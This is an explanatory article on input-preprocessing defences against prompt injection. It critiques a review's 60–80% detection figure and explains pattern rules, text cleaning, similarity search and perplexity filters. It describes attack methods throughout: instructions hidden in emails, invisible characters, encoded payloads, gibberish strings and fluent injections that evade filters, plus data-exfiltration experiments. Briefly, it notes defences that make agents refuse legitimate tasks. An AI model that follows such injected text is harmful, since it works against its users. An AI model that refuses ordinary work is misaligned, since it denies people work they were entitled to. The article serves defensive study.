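# Input preprocessing against prompt injection and its reported 60–80% detection rates

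## What is prompt injection, and where does input preprocessing act?

Prompt injection is an attack on software, such as a chatbot, search tool or email assistant, that is built around a large language model, a program that continues text one fragment at a time. The attacker places text, called the payload, where the model will process it, and the payload makes the model follow the attacker's instruction instead of, or as well as, the user's. Input preprocessing is one family of defences, which check, clean, rewrite or mark incoming text before the model acts on it. A systematic review from 2026 reports that such defences detect 60–80% of attacks, but that range is hard to interpret without knowing what the defences do to a text and what counts as detection.

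A user asks an AI assistant to summarise an email about next week's team lunch. The email contains the place and time, followed by an instruction for any AI assistant processing it to end the summary with a remark about penguins. A human secretary would treat that instruction as an odd part of the email, but the assistant may well follow it. The result here is harmless, though the mechanism would be the same if the instruction were to hand over the user's other emails.

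The problem starts when the application joins its own instructions, the user's request and the email into one long text and sends it to the model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that the model does not separate instructions from data, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). He compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which fixes in advance which part is the command, so that the database engine never interprets the rest as one. Language models have no equivalent, and he thinks it quite possible that they never will.

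Chat systems wrap text in tags that mark it as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give some tags more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these tags affect the way a model represents text. They wrapped identical web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the text was identical, the probe could only learn the effect of the tag. They then gave the model text that was written in the style of a user but tagged as tool output, and the probe mostly classified it as user text. So the tag is only one of the cues the model uses to identify the source of text, and the attacker controls the others.

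Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, put the attack into symbols, and later work has largely kept their scheme. The user has a target task, made of an instruction $s^t$ and data $x^t$. Without an attack the model $f$ returns $f(s^t \oplus x^t)$, where $\oplus$ joins two strings. The attacker has an injected task with its own instruction $s^e$ and its own data $x^e$, and an attack $\mathcal{A}$ is a way of working these into the target data:

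$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{A}(x^t, s^e, x^e)$$

The model now receives $s^t \oplus \tilde{x}$, and the attack succeeds if the model performs the injected task instead of the target task. In the lunch example, $s^t$ is the request for a summary, $x^t$ is the honest part of the email, $s^e$ is the request for a closing remark, and $x^e$ is the penguins. The attacker can change only the data, not the user's instruction or the model.

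"Instead of" is a little narrow, since the assistant in the example did both tasks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that a hijacked system may perform the attacker's task in addition to the user's. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) defines success more concretely. Each task has a correct response, and the attack works if the model's output means the same as the correct response to the injected task.

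### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a direct injection, the attacker types the text to the model. In an indirect injection, the text arrives in something the model processes on a user's behalf, such as a web page, an email, a file or a tool result. The lunch email is an indirect injection. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, when most people assumed that the attacker was the person at the keyboard. They described several routes: public pages that a search brings up, including text on them that human visitors cannot see, emails sent to an assistant, and code in public repositories. They also described a route between the two kinds, in which a user copies a passage from the attacker's website and pastes it into a chat without noticing the injected text.

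A user's own message is supposed to contain instructions, so a detector that screens direct input has to separate bad instructions from good ones. In a retrieved document, an instruction addressed to the assistant is usually suspicious in itself. However, in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe tasks in which an agent (a system that lets a model use tools over many steps) has permission to act on what it finds, for instance by following a configuration file. A filter that strips every instruction from outside text would break those tasks.

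A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to produce content its makers trained it to refuse. Liu and colleagues distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection by whose task the model performs. A jailbreaker wants the model to perform the unsafe task in the prompt, while someone who injects a prompt wants it to perform a different task, which can be harmless.

Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, part of a widely used list of security risks, counts it as one. The software developer Willison (2024) argued that the two are different and that people keep confusing the terms. He also faulted an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, on the same point. The 2025 edition groups jailbreaks and direct injections under "direct prompting attacks" but defines each separately.

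The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injections matters because the same tools are used against both. Liu and colleagues adapted three jailbreak defences to injections: paraphrasing, retokenisation (splitting words into unusual pieces) and a test for unnatural-looking text. A detection rate measured on jailbreaks may not hold for injections, and a rate measured on a mix of the two may not hold for either.

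### One email through the pipeline

The lunch email passes through five stages on its way to becoming a summary.

source → preprocessing → protected model → tool call → output check

The source is the inbox, and anyone with the address can write to it. Preprocessing receives the text next, including any parts that the mail program would hide from a reader. Whatever it lets through is joined to the user's request and goes to the protected model, which does the user's task. The model may write its summary at once, or it may first produce a tool call, which is a request for other software to run a named tool with given settings, such as a calendar look-up. An output check can inspect the summary or the proposed call before either takes effect.

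An agent works in a loop. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the model generates a tool call, the surrounding software executes it, and the result is added to the same running text as the user's request before the model takes its next step. Each result is new text from outside. If the calendar entry for the lunch carries its own payload, a filter that examined only the email cannot catch it, so preprocessing has to cover every path by which outside text comes in. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that some systems did not apply their input filters to retrieved text.

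Preprocessing can do four things with the email. It can classify the email as injected or clean, as a detector does, and the application must then act on the verdict by dropping the message, warning the user or just logging the event. It can clean the email by removing something, such as invisible characters or the sentence about penguins. It can rewrite the email, for instance as a paraphrase, in the hope that the injected instruction is lost in the rewording. Or it can leave the words unchanged and mark the email as data, with delimiters or some other signal to the model. NIST lists examples of all four among its mitigations.

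Only preprocessing that gives a verdict on whether an input contains a payload can have a detection rate. Paraphrasing an email or putting it between delimiters produces no verdict, so one can instead measure whether the attack still works afterwards. Whether cleaning has a detection rate depends on the method. Stripping invisible characters from every message involves no judgement about any of them, but a step that searches for instructions and deletes them includes a detector, whose hits can be counted.

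Liu and colleagues similarly divide defenses into detection and prevention, but their categories don't match preprocessing exactly. One of their detectors checks whether the model's response is a valid answer to the user's task, so it belongs to the output check. One of their prevention methods changes the instruction prompt and leaves the data alone.

### What a detector gets right and wrong

Suppose a detector faces 100 emails with an injection and 100 without. The numbers are invented.

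| | Flagged as injected | Passed as clean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 injected emails | 70 hits | 30 misses |
| 100 clean emails | 5 false alarms | 95 correct passes |

The detection rate, also called the true positive rate or recall, is the share of injected inputs that the detector flags, here 70 of 100, or 70%. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the remaining 30%. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags, here 5 of 100, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that contain an injection, here 70 of 75, or 93%.

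Liu and colleagues define a detector as a function $h$ that returns 1 for a flagged input and 0 otherwise. The false positive rate is the average of $h(x^t)$ over clean data, and the detection rate is the average of $h(\mathcal{A}(x^t, s^e, x^e))$ over injected data. The detection rate depends on the attack $\mathcal{A}$, so a detector has a separate rate for each attack, or for each mixture of attacks that a tester puts together.

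A high detection rate is also easy to achieve if false alarms don't matter. A detector that flags every email catches every injection but is useless. Most detectors compute a score and flag whatever lies above a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. According to Jia and colleagues, false alarms make the system refuse or delay tasks, irritate users, take up staff time with inspecting harmless messages, and eventually lead operators to switch the detector off.

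Precision also depends on how common attacks are. Half of the emails in the table contained an injection, a far higher share than in any real inbox. If the same detector scans 10,000 emails of which 100 contain an injection, and its detection and false positive rates stay the same, it still catches 70 of the injections. But it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 clean emails, or 495, so precision falls to about 12%.

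None of these figures measures the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks after which the protected model does what the attacker wanted. This rate can be far below the miss rate because the model may not act on a payload that reaches it. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise a web page while it had access to a file of secrets, and the page hid an instruction to send that file to an outside server. They describe no input detector in this set-up, so in effect every injection was a miss. Over 100 attacks, plain injections of this kind succeeded only 0–2% of the time on every model but one. The exception, the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, leaked the file 26% of the time.

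If the application blocks whatever the detector flags, the two quantities combine simply:

attack success rate = miss rate × share of missed injections that the model follows

If the detector misses 30 of 100 attacks, as in the table, a model that follows 2% of the injections that reach it will let fewer than one attack succeed. A model that follows 26% will let about eight succeed. Older models could be much worse. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the injections that one of their detectors missed, and it carried out the injected task correctly more than 80% of the time in most pairings of attack and user task where the detector missed any. At 80%, the detector in the table would let 24 of 100 attacks succeed.

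Multiplying the second factor from one experiment by a miss rate from another would be a mistake, because the injections that get past a detector are not a random sample of all injections. Some may get through because they are so heavily disguised that the model cannot make sense of them either. Others may pass because they look like ordinary user requests, which models are most inclined to follow. Ye and colleagues sorted 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data by how strongly the model's internal activations registered the injection as coming from the user, and the success rate rose from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest.

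## Where does the figure of 60–80% come from?

The figure comes from *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, a literature review by Geng, Xu and colleagues published in *Computers, Materials & Continua* in February 2026. The figure appears in the abstract and the conclusion, both times without a citation or a calculation, but not in the chapter on defences. The review does not define "detection rate", although it defines a successful attack as one where the model's output is at least 70% similar to what the attacker wanted.

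### How the review gathered its evidence

For their systematic review, Geng and colleagues searched nine databases on 4 August 2025 for papers on language models that also mentioned a term such as "prompt injection", "adversarial prompt" or "jailbreak". Of the 586 studies they found, 243 came from Google Scholar, 91 from seven other databases, and 252 from arXiv, where researchers post papers without peer review. Screening left 108 studies, and following references and citations added another 20, for a total of 128.

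The abstract and conclusion describe all 128 studies as peer-reviewed, but the inclusion criteria admit arXiv preprints. Geng and colleagues cite many studies as preprints, including nine of the 15 defences they label input preprocessing. This probably doesn't seriously weaken the evidence, since preprints can be good and some of these may have passed peer review elsewhere. But it is wrong to describe the 60–80% figure as a finding from 128 peer-reviewed studies.

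Two reviewers divided the studies between them and filled in a form for each one, and a third checked the entries. The form has a free-text field called "defense effectiveness" but no separate field for a detection rate, a false positive rate or the threshold behind them. The reviewers could have typed percentages into the free-text field, but a paper may report dozens of results for different attacks and models, so turning the entries into one range requires a rule for which results to take and how to combine them. The methods section gives no such rule. It states only that quantitative data were extracted from the form and used to report results.

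Readers also cannot reconstruct the range from the completed forms, because the paper does not include them and its data availability statement reads "Not applicable".

Two authors applied a quality checklist to all 128 studies, with questions about the clarity of the method, the experiments and the metrics. They intended to exclude the studies that failed, but they excluded none.

### The other numbers in the same paper

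The abstract reports 60–80% detection for input preprocessing and "up to 95% protection against known patterns" for defences built into a system's architecture. These figures can't be used to rank the two, because detection and protection are different quantities, and the first figure is a range for unspecified attacks while the second is a maximum for known ones.

Geng and colleagues do add in the abstract that significant gaps remain against novel attacks. They quantify those gaps only in a paragraph on limitations in the chapter on defences. There they report that input filters detect over 90% of known attacks but fewer than 40% of novel variants, with a false positive rate of 15–30%. They cite no source for any of these numbers. The conclusion repeats the false positive rates but not the drop in detection.

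A test that mixed known and novel attacks could produce a rate in between, but the paper describes no such test. The figures may also cover different methods. The 60–80% applies to "input preprocessing" in the abstract and to "input-level defenses" in the conclusion, while the numbers in the limitations paragraph apply to "input filtering mechanisms". That paragraph lists prompt engineering separately, with attack success rates of 40–60% for attacks that tell the model to ignore its context. Yet the paper's list of input preprocessing defences includes Spotlighting, which it describes as prompt engineering. The 90% and the 40% therefore seem to cover a narrower group of methods than the 60–80%, but it is unclear which ones.

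The false positive rates would be a serious obstacle in practice. In the inbox from the previous section, 100 of the 10,000 emails contain an injection. A detector with a 60–80% detection rate would catch 60 to 80 of them. At a false positive rate of 15% it would also flag 1,485 clean emails, and at 30% it would flag 2,970, which is about 19 to 50 false alarms for every injection caught. Geng and colleagues recommend deploying input filtering as the first defence and keeping the false positive rate below 2%, but they don't explain how to reduce it from 15–30%.

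### What counts as input preprocessing

The review lists 37 defences and assigns 15 to input preprocessing, 12 to system architecture and 10 to the model itself. The abstract calls them 37 distinct approaches, but that count is too high. One entry is AgentDojo, an environment for testing agents, and another is the critical evaluation by Jia and colleagues, which tests other people's defences. InjecGuard and PIGuard look like two versions of one detector, since their papers share the first two authors and the training method. A paper by Choi and colleagues uses "prompt injection" in an unrelated sense, for building a fixed prompt into a model's parameters. Geng and colleagues themselves describe the purpose of that method as saving time and computing costs.

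The 15 input preprocessing defences are also a mixed group. The table below sorts them by what they do, based on the review's descriptions.

| What the method does | Defences |
|---|---|
| Gives a verdict on the input | Erase-and-check (deletes parts of a prompt and checks the rest); UniGuardian (detects several kinds of attack); PromptArmor (uses an ordinary language model as a guard) |
| Changes or marks the input | Paraphrasing; SmoothLLM (makes random changes to characters); goal prioritisation (adds control instructions); Spotlighting (marks where text came from); boundary-aware defence (from a benchmark called BIPIA) |
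| Checks the output | Self-Refine (has a model improve its own answers); instruction referencing (filters responses by the instruction they refer to); LLM Self Defense (has a model check for harmful content) |
| Combines several layers, or is hard to place | GUARDIAN (three tiers of defence); a study of prompts and filters from a hacking competition; FATH (uses authentication codes); a method that turns attack techniques into defences |

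Some of these placements are debatable. SmoothLLM gives the model several altered copies of a prompt and compares its answers, so it could also count as an output check. The review describes LLM Self Defense only as a self-check for harmful content, which might look at the input. The layered systems may well contain a detector. Still, only three of the 15 clearly classify the input as an attack or not, so only those three clearly have a detection rate.

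Many of the 15 also address a different problem, jailbreaking. Geng and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections in their methods section, much as Liu and colleagues do, but Geng and colleagues used "jailbreak" as a search term and their exclusion criteria let jailbreak papers through. The papers on SmoothLLM and goal prioritisation have "jailbreaking attacks" in their titles. Paraphrasing and erase-and-check are in the review for their results on adversarial prompts, which try to get past a model's safety training. LLM Self Defense checks for harmful content, so it probably wouldn't flag a harmless injected instruction, such as a request to end a summary with a remark about penguins.

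Several tools built solely to detect prompt injections are missing from the input preprocessing category. The paper lists PIGuard, InjecGuard and DataSentinel under model-level defences, perhaps because these detectors are themselves trained models. It also puts PromptShield, a benchmark for training and testing detectors, there. A trained detector that examines text before it reaches the protected model is still input preprocessing in any ordinary sense of the term. Two classifiers that work on embeddings (numerical representations of text) appear in the discussion of system architecture instead.

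The paper is also inconsistent about which papers it counts as input preprocessing. The section on the category discusses 20 papers, five more than the list does. At least two of those five present detectors. One uses changes in the model's internal state to look for instructions in retrieved documents, and the other examines the model's attention patterns. If the 60–80% figure summarizes the whole category, it is unclear whether these two contributed to it.

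### Is there a derivation in the tables?

The most promising candidate is a table in which Geng and colleagues compare seven defences, five of them forms of input preprocessing. It gives attack success rates with and without each defence, but no detection rates. The last column below is the "defense success rate", calculated with the review's own formula of one minus the attack success rate.

| Defence | Model named in the review | Attack success without defence | Attack success with defence | Defence success rate |
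|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Vicuna | 98.1% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna | 79.0% | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| Erase-and-check | DistilBERT (as the filter) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 50.0% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| Boundary-aware defence | GPT-4 | 31.0% | 24.1% | 75.9% |

Four of the five defences score 95% or higher. Only the boundary-aware defence scores between 60% and 80%, and the defence itself contributes little to that score. GPT-4 resisted 69% of the attacks with no defence, so by this formula an undefended model would also fall in the 60–80% range. If the score is instead the share of otherwise successful attacks that each defence stopped, the boundary-aware defence drops to 22%, the others range from 94% to 100%, and none falls between 60% and 80%.

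The two remaining rows cover defences that the review classes as system architecture. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that checks inputs and outputs, reduced attack success from 7% to 1%. Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text, reduced it from 57.7% to 27.8%, for a defence success rate of 72%. That rate is within the 60–80% range, and sandwiching does act on the input. But only two of the seven results fall within the range, and one of them comes from another category, so they are a weak basis for the headline figure.

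Another table, a timeline that pairs attacks with the defences that followed them, contains no rates and puts at least one step in the wrong order. According to the timeline, attackers developed GCG, a method that searches automatically for text that breaks a model's safety training, to get past early defences like paraphrasing and SmoothLLM. But the preprint numbers in the reference list date GCG to July 2023, paraphrasing to September and SmoothLLM to October. The effectiveness table also gives SmoothLLM's result against GCG.

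A third table covers ten evaluation platforms and lists the attacks, datasets and metrics each one uses. It gives no results, so it cannot be the source of the range. Oddly, Geng and colleagues cite it as evidence that defences vary in effectiveness across attack types.

One other performance claim in the paper can be traced. In their deployment advice, the authors state that combining input filters, hardened models and output checks "achieves" an attack success rate below 5%, and they refer to a later section for the details. In that section, 5% is a target they suggest for high-security applications, not a measurement. The 60–80% figure may similarly be the authors' general impression of the literature. It may also come from numbers in the unpublished forms, and the paper doesn't give enough information to tell which.

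### Can it still be read as an average?

The 15 defences don't have comparable measurements to average. Paraphrasers and methods that revise the model's answers have no detection rate. If the average covers only the methods that have one, it rests on a handful of papers that the authors never identify, and it leaves out most of the dedicated detectors. If it treats attack success rates as detection rates, it mixes the detector's behaviour with the protected model's, and also mixes jailbreaks with prompt injections.

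The 60–80% figure also can't be read as the range within which individual filters fall, because the same authors report that filters detect over 90% of known attacks and under 40% of novel ones.

Geng and colleagues complain that studies use such different metrics and datasets that their results are hard to compare directly. They propose that future work report attack success, false positives and running costs on shared benchmarks. Their complaint is reasonable, but it also applies to their own 60–80% figure. The safest reading of that figure is as a rough, undocumented estimate of how filters performed in the literature up to August 2025. It would be a mistake to use it in a risk calculation as the detection rate of a particular product.

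### How other reviews approach the question

A second review, *Prompt Injection Attacks in Large Language Models and AI Agent Systems* (Gulyamov, Gulyamov and colleagues, 2026), appeared a month earlier. It draws on 45 main sources from January 2023 to October 2025, including academic papers, company security reports and disclosures of real incidents. The reviewers set out to judge defences by true and false positive rates together, as well as by computing requirements, ease of deployment and robustness against attackers who adapt.

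The abstract of that review gives no detection rate for any type of defence, although it does report that an attack using five crafted documents manipulates a system's answers 90% of the time. The review mainly recommends combining several layers of protection, and it proposes its own five-layer framework, PALADIN. Gulyamov and colleagues separate jailbreaks from prompt injection less strictly than Geng and colleagues do. They report that OWASP distinguishes the two, but their own classification of attacks treats direct prompt injection and jailbreaking as the same thing, so pooling results from their sources would run into the same problem.

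Wang and colleagues collected 78 papers up to 20 October 2025, 37 about attacks and 41 about defences. They sort defences by whether they act on the text, the model, or the execution of the model's actions. The text-level defences are the closest match to input preprocessing. In selecting attack papers, they excluded those about jailbreaking agents, whereas Geng and colleagues searched for jailbreaks by name.

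They also tested eight defences themselves, on a new benchmark called AgentPI. For each defence they measured the attack success rate, how well the agent still did its job, and how much time and how many tokens it used. They found that text-level defences were efficient but couldn't give robust guarantees against sophisticated payloads. Execution-level defences could use up to three times the resources of an undefended agent, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks. Because every defence was tested on the same benchmark, these results can be compared with one another, unlike percentages taken from 15 separate papers. However, they measured security by attack success rate, not detection rate, so their results can't be used to confirm or refute a detection rate of 60–80%.

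## How do rules, text cleaning and perplexity tests detect injections?

The simplest preprocessing methods don't need training on labelled attacks. Pattern rules look for suspicious wording, text cleaning removes tricks used to disguise an attack, similarity search compares a text with stored attacks, and perplexity tests measure how unusual a text is. Most of these methods are fast and need little compute, but how much they catch depends heavily on the attack.

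### Pattern rules

The simplest pattern rule is a list of banned phrases. A regular expression is more flexible because it can match many wordings at once, such as "ignore" or "disregard" followed within a few words by "instructions" or "rules".

A filter usually has many rules and must turn their matches into one verdict. Prakash, Lind and De La Cruz (2026), in *Hybrid Real-time Framework for Detecting Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks*, give each rule $r_i$ a weight $\alpha_i$. If $r_i(x)$ is 1 when the rule matches text $x$ and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

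$$s_1(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i\, r_i(x), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i = 1$$

and the filter blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Their rules cover words such as "admin" and "sudo", database commands, semicolons, and phrases that tell a model to drop its earlier instructions.

Suppose a filter has three rules, weighted by how serious a match is: 0.5 for override phrases, 0.3 for mentions of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and 0.2 for long encoded strings. Its threshold for blocking a text is 0.4. A colleague forwards a security bulletin about prompt injection that quotes a typical attack on the system prompt. The bulletin is harmless, but it matches the first two rules and scores 0.8, so the filter blocks it. The lunch email with its penguin instruction matches none of the rules, so it scores 0 and gets through.

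The rules can't distinguish a quoted attack from a real one, and they miss instructions that use none of the listed words. Adding more words would catch more paraphrases, but it would also block more bulletins, because words like "root" and "admin" are common in any IT department's ordinary email.

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested 26 detectors, nearly all based on regular expressions, on several public collections. The detectors are part of prompt-shield, an open-source filter that Munirathinam develops, so the tests were not independent.

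| Collection | Contents | Attacks flagged | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | Chatbot prompts, many with paraphrased attacks | 1 of 60 (2%) | 0 of 56 |
| LLMail-Inject | Attacks from a public email challenge | 978 of 1,000 (98%) | no clean texts |
| NotInject | Harmless prompts with words typical of attacks | no attacks | 3 of 339 (1%) |
| AgentDojo | Agent tasks | 17 of 35 (49%) | 11 of 97 (11%) |
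| Templates from Liu and colleagues | Five ways of injecting a task | 128 of 200 (64%) | 0 of 8 |
| Garak | Attacks from a vulnerability scanner | 3,294 of 5,968 (55%) | no clean texts |
| InjecAgent | Tool results with injections | 1,796 of 2,108 (85%) | no clean texts |

The same rules caught 98% of the attacks in the LLMail-Inject collection and 2% of those in deepset. Munirathinam explains that LLMail-Inject consists mostly of direct override phrases, which the rules target, while deepset consists mostly of paraphrases.

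The last three collections have a combined detection rate of 63%, within the review's 60–80% range. But the rate was about 92% for explicit overrides, 99% for attempts to extract data and only 37% for injections that resemble ordinary tasks. Garak also includes attempts to provoke toxic output. The rules caught none of these, and Munirathinam considers them outside the job of an input filter. An operator whose attackers write injections that look like ordinary tasks can expect a rate much closer to 37% than to 63%.

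### Cleaning the text

Pattern rules compare characters, so they can fail when the stored characters differ from what a person sees on screen. Cleaning converts the text to a standard form before the rules run, but each step can damage legitimate text.

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has several versions of many letters, such as full-width, circled and mathematical ones. The stronger forms of Unicode normalisation replace these with the plain letter, so a rule that matches an ordinary phrase also matches it in decorative lettering. They also turn 10² into 102, which would be a serious error in a formula or an invoice. They don't merge lookalikes from different alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a", because these are different letters. A filter can use a separate table to replace lookalikes, but applying the table everywhere would garble Russian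 text.

Text cleaning can remove zero-width spaces, text-direction marks and other characters that most programs don't display. These characters can break up a word so that a rule no longer matches it, or carry hidden text to the model. However, removing them can also damage legitimate text. Persian uses an invisible character in its normal spelling, and several Indian scripts use them to select the right letter shape. A family emoji may split into separate people, and the flag of Scotland becomes a plain black flag.

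Web pages and many emails also contain markup, the codes that control layout. Stripping markup removes comments and scripts, but a simple stripper can make a human reviewer's job harder without making the model any safer. If an attacker has hidden a sentence by making it white on a white background, deleting the colour code leaves the sentence in place. A better cleaner keeps only the text a person would see, but it may lose image descriptions written for blind readers or the contents of a menu that opens on a click.

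Some payloads are encoded, for example in Base64, which represents any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A cleaner can decode these passages and pass the result to the rules. But many harmless strings, including file identifiers and digital signatures, look like encoded text and decode to nonsense, so it is safer to scan a decoded copy and leave the original unchanged. It is also safer to limit how many layers the cleaner will decode, since an attacker can encode a text repeatedly.

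Cleaning can also remove evidence of an attack. A long run of invisible characters in an English email is suspicious, but a detector that receives only the cleaned text can't take them into account. Prakash and colleagues left their test prompts uncleaned, partly because they worried that changing the wording could remove or distort attack patterns. A filter can avoid this problem by checking the text before and after cleaning.

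### Similarity to stored attacks

Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so a filter can use them to recognise a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. The filter keeps the embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_M$ of known attacks and compares each new text $x$ with all of them. In the version that Prakash and colleagues describe, the score is the similarity to the closest match:

$$s_{\text{sim}}(x) = \max_{j \le M} \cos(\phi(x), v_j)$$

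Here $\phi(x)$ is the embedding of the new text. The cosine is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. With a threshold of 0.8, a reworded copy of a stored attack might score 0.88 and an ordinary lunch email 0.15. The security bulletin might score 0.82 and cause another false alarm, because it has the same subject as the attacks. (These scores are invented.)

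Injections are also harder to detect in long emails, because the embedding of a long email mostly reflects its main topic and one injected sentence may barely change it. Comparing the email sentence by sentence helps, but gives the filter more chances to raise a false alarm.

Munirathinam points out that similarity search can't catch an attack whose meaning is unlike that of any stored attack. Operators can add new attacks to the collection, but only after someone has identified them. Prakash and colleagues combine the similarity score with a trained classifier's score and don't report how many attacks the similarity search catches by itself.

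### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and for a text $x$ of $n$ tokens the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

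Suppose the text is "Lunch is at noon", and the model gives its four tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05. Their product is 0.001, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 1,000, or about 5.6. If a random fragment with a probability of 0.00001 replaces "noon", the perplexity rises to about 47.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, tested this idea on jailbreaks. They used GCG, the automatic search method mentioned earlier, to generate 1,407 prompts that each joined a harmful request to a machine-made string. GCG chooses tokens for their effect on the target model rather than readability, so the strings are mostly gibberish. Nearly 90% of the prompts had a perplexity above 1,000 when measured with GPT-2, a small, older language model. But 79 jailbreaks written by people had low perplexity, similar to ordinary text.

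Alon and Kamfonas also measured about 175,000 clean prompts, and some had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks. High scores were especially common in short prompts with code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. The best single threshold for separating attacks from clean prompts was about 1,000, and a typo can push a clean prompt over it. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd".

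Training a classifier on perplexity and length together addressed the false alarms, because the attacks are long, while many of the clean prompts with the highest perplexity are very short. In the test, the classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks but none of the 23 written by people.

#### Setting the threshold

An operator can set a perplexity filter's threshold without examples of attacks. The operator measures the perplexity of many clean texts and chooses a value that few of them exceed, so the threshold depends on which texts are used.

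In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of harmful requests without any machine-made strings, so it flagged none of those requests. It caught nearly every GCG attack, but it also flagged ordinary instructions from another collection, 6% of them on average across five models and 11% with Vicuna. They concluded that a filter alone was too heavy-handed, and suggested passing suspicious prompts to other defences instead of discarding them.

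#### Finding a short passage in a long text

An average over a whole email can hide a short strange passage. Suppose an email has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, so its perplexity is 10. An attacker inserts ten tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of 0.0001. The gibberish alone has a perplexity of 10,000, but the perplexity of the whole email rises only to

$$10^{(100 \times 1 + 10 \times 4)/110} \approx 19$$

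If clean emails often reach 30, the filter will pass this one.

A windowed test splits the email into short pieces, computes the perplexity of each and uses the highest value. With ten-token windows, a window that contains all the gibberish scores 10,000. If the gibberish is split evenly between two adjacent windows, each scores about 316, which still stands out.

The threshold for windows has to be higher than for whole texts, because even a clean email may contain a strange-looking name or web address. When Jain and colleagues used ten-token windows, the average share of ordinary instructions flagged rose from 6% to 9%. The best window length also depends on the attack. Jain and colleagues tested attack strings of five to 20 tokens and found that ten-token windows worked best on average, while Google found that 20-token windows worked best on its own data.

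#### Fluent injections

Now suppose the ten inserted tokens form a normal English instruction, and each has a probability of 0.05. The window has a perplexity of only 20, and plenty of harmless windows would score higher. Windowing doesn't help here because no part of the text is unusual.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google researchers tested a perplexity filter on emails containing injections meant to make Gemini 1.5 models leak a user's passport number. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean emails, the filter caught 75% of the gibberish attacks on the smaller model, Flash, and 69% of those on the larger one, Pro. On Pro, it caught none of the attacks from two other methods, which produce readable text.

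The filter's detection rate on Pro would be 69%, within the 60–80% range, if a test used only gibberish attacks. It would be 23% with an equal mix of all three kinds of attack, and zero with only readable attacks.

Fluent attacks can have lower perplexity than clean text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports perplexity results for a related attack, in which planted documents spoil the answers of a system that retrieves text for a model. The results are given as AUC, the probability that a random attack document has a higher perplexity than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.55 and 0.76 on two collections of general questions, but 0.20 on financial texts, because the planted documents there were more fluent than the real ones. A filter for high perplexity would mainly have removed legitimate financial documents.

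Newer methods look at how perplexity changes within a text. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* proposes a detector that judges individual tokens. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, argue that a single spike isn't good evidence of an attack, so their detector adds up small increases in the model's uncertainty and raises an alarm only if they persist. In their main test, they matched the perplexity of clean and attack prompts so a detector couldn't succeed just by flagging difficult text. Their method is for machine-generated strings, though, and an injection that a person writes in the style of the surrounding email may not cause a lasting increase.

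### Two systems that combine methods

Munirathinam proposes seven techniques from other fields to supplement the pattern rules, and has implemented four. One uses sequence alignment, which biologists developed to find related stretches of DNA or protein. It compares a text with 187 stored attack phrases and gives 3 points for each matching word, 2 for a synonym, and −1 for a mismatch or a gap. A four-word phrase scores 12 against itself and 8 if synonyms replace all four words. With this addition, prompt-shield caught 14 of the 60 attacks in deepset instead of 1, with no new false alarms there. On NotInject, false alarms rose from 3 to 13 of 339. For example, a harmless request to see the instructions for a chemistry demonstration can resemble a stored attack.

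Another technique compares the writing style of neighbouring 50-token passages, because a payload usually has a different author from the rest of the document. Munirathinam first tested it on artificial documents built with knowledge of what the detectors measure. The rules and the style detector together caught all 30 attacks and flagged none of the 50 clean documents.

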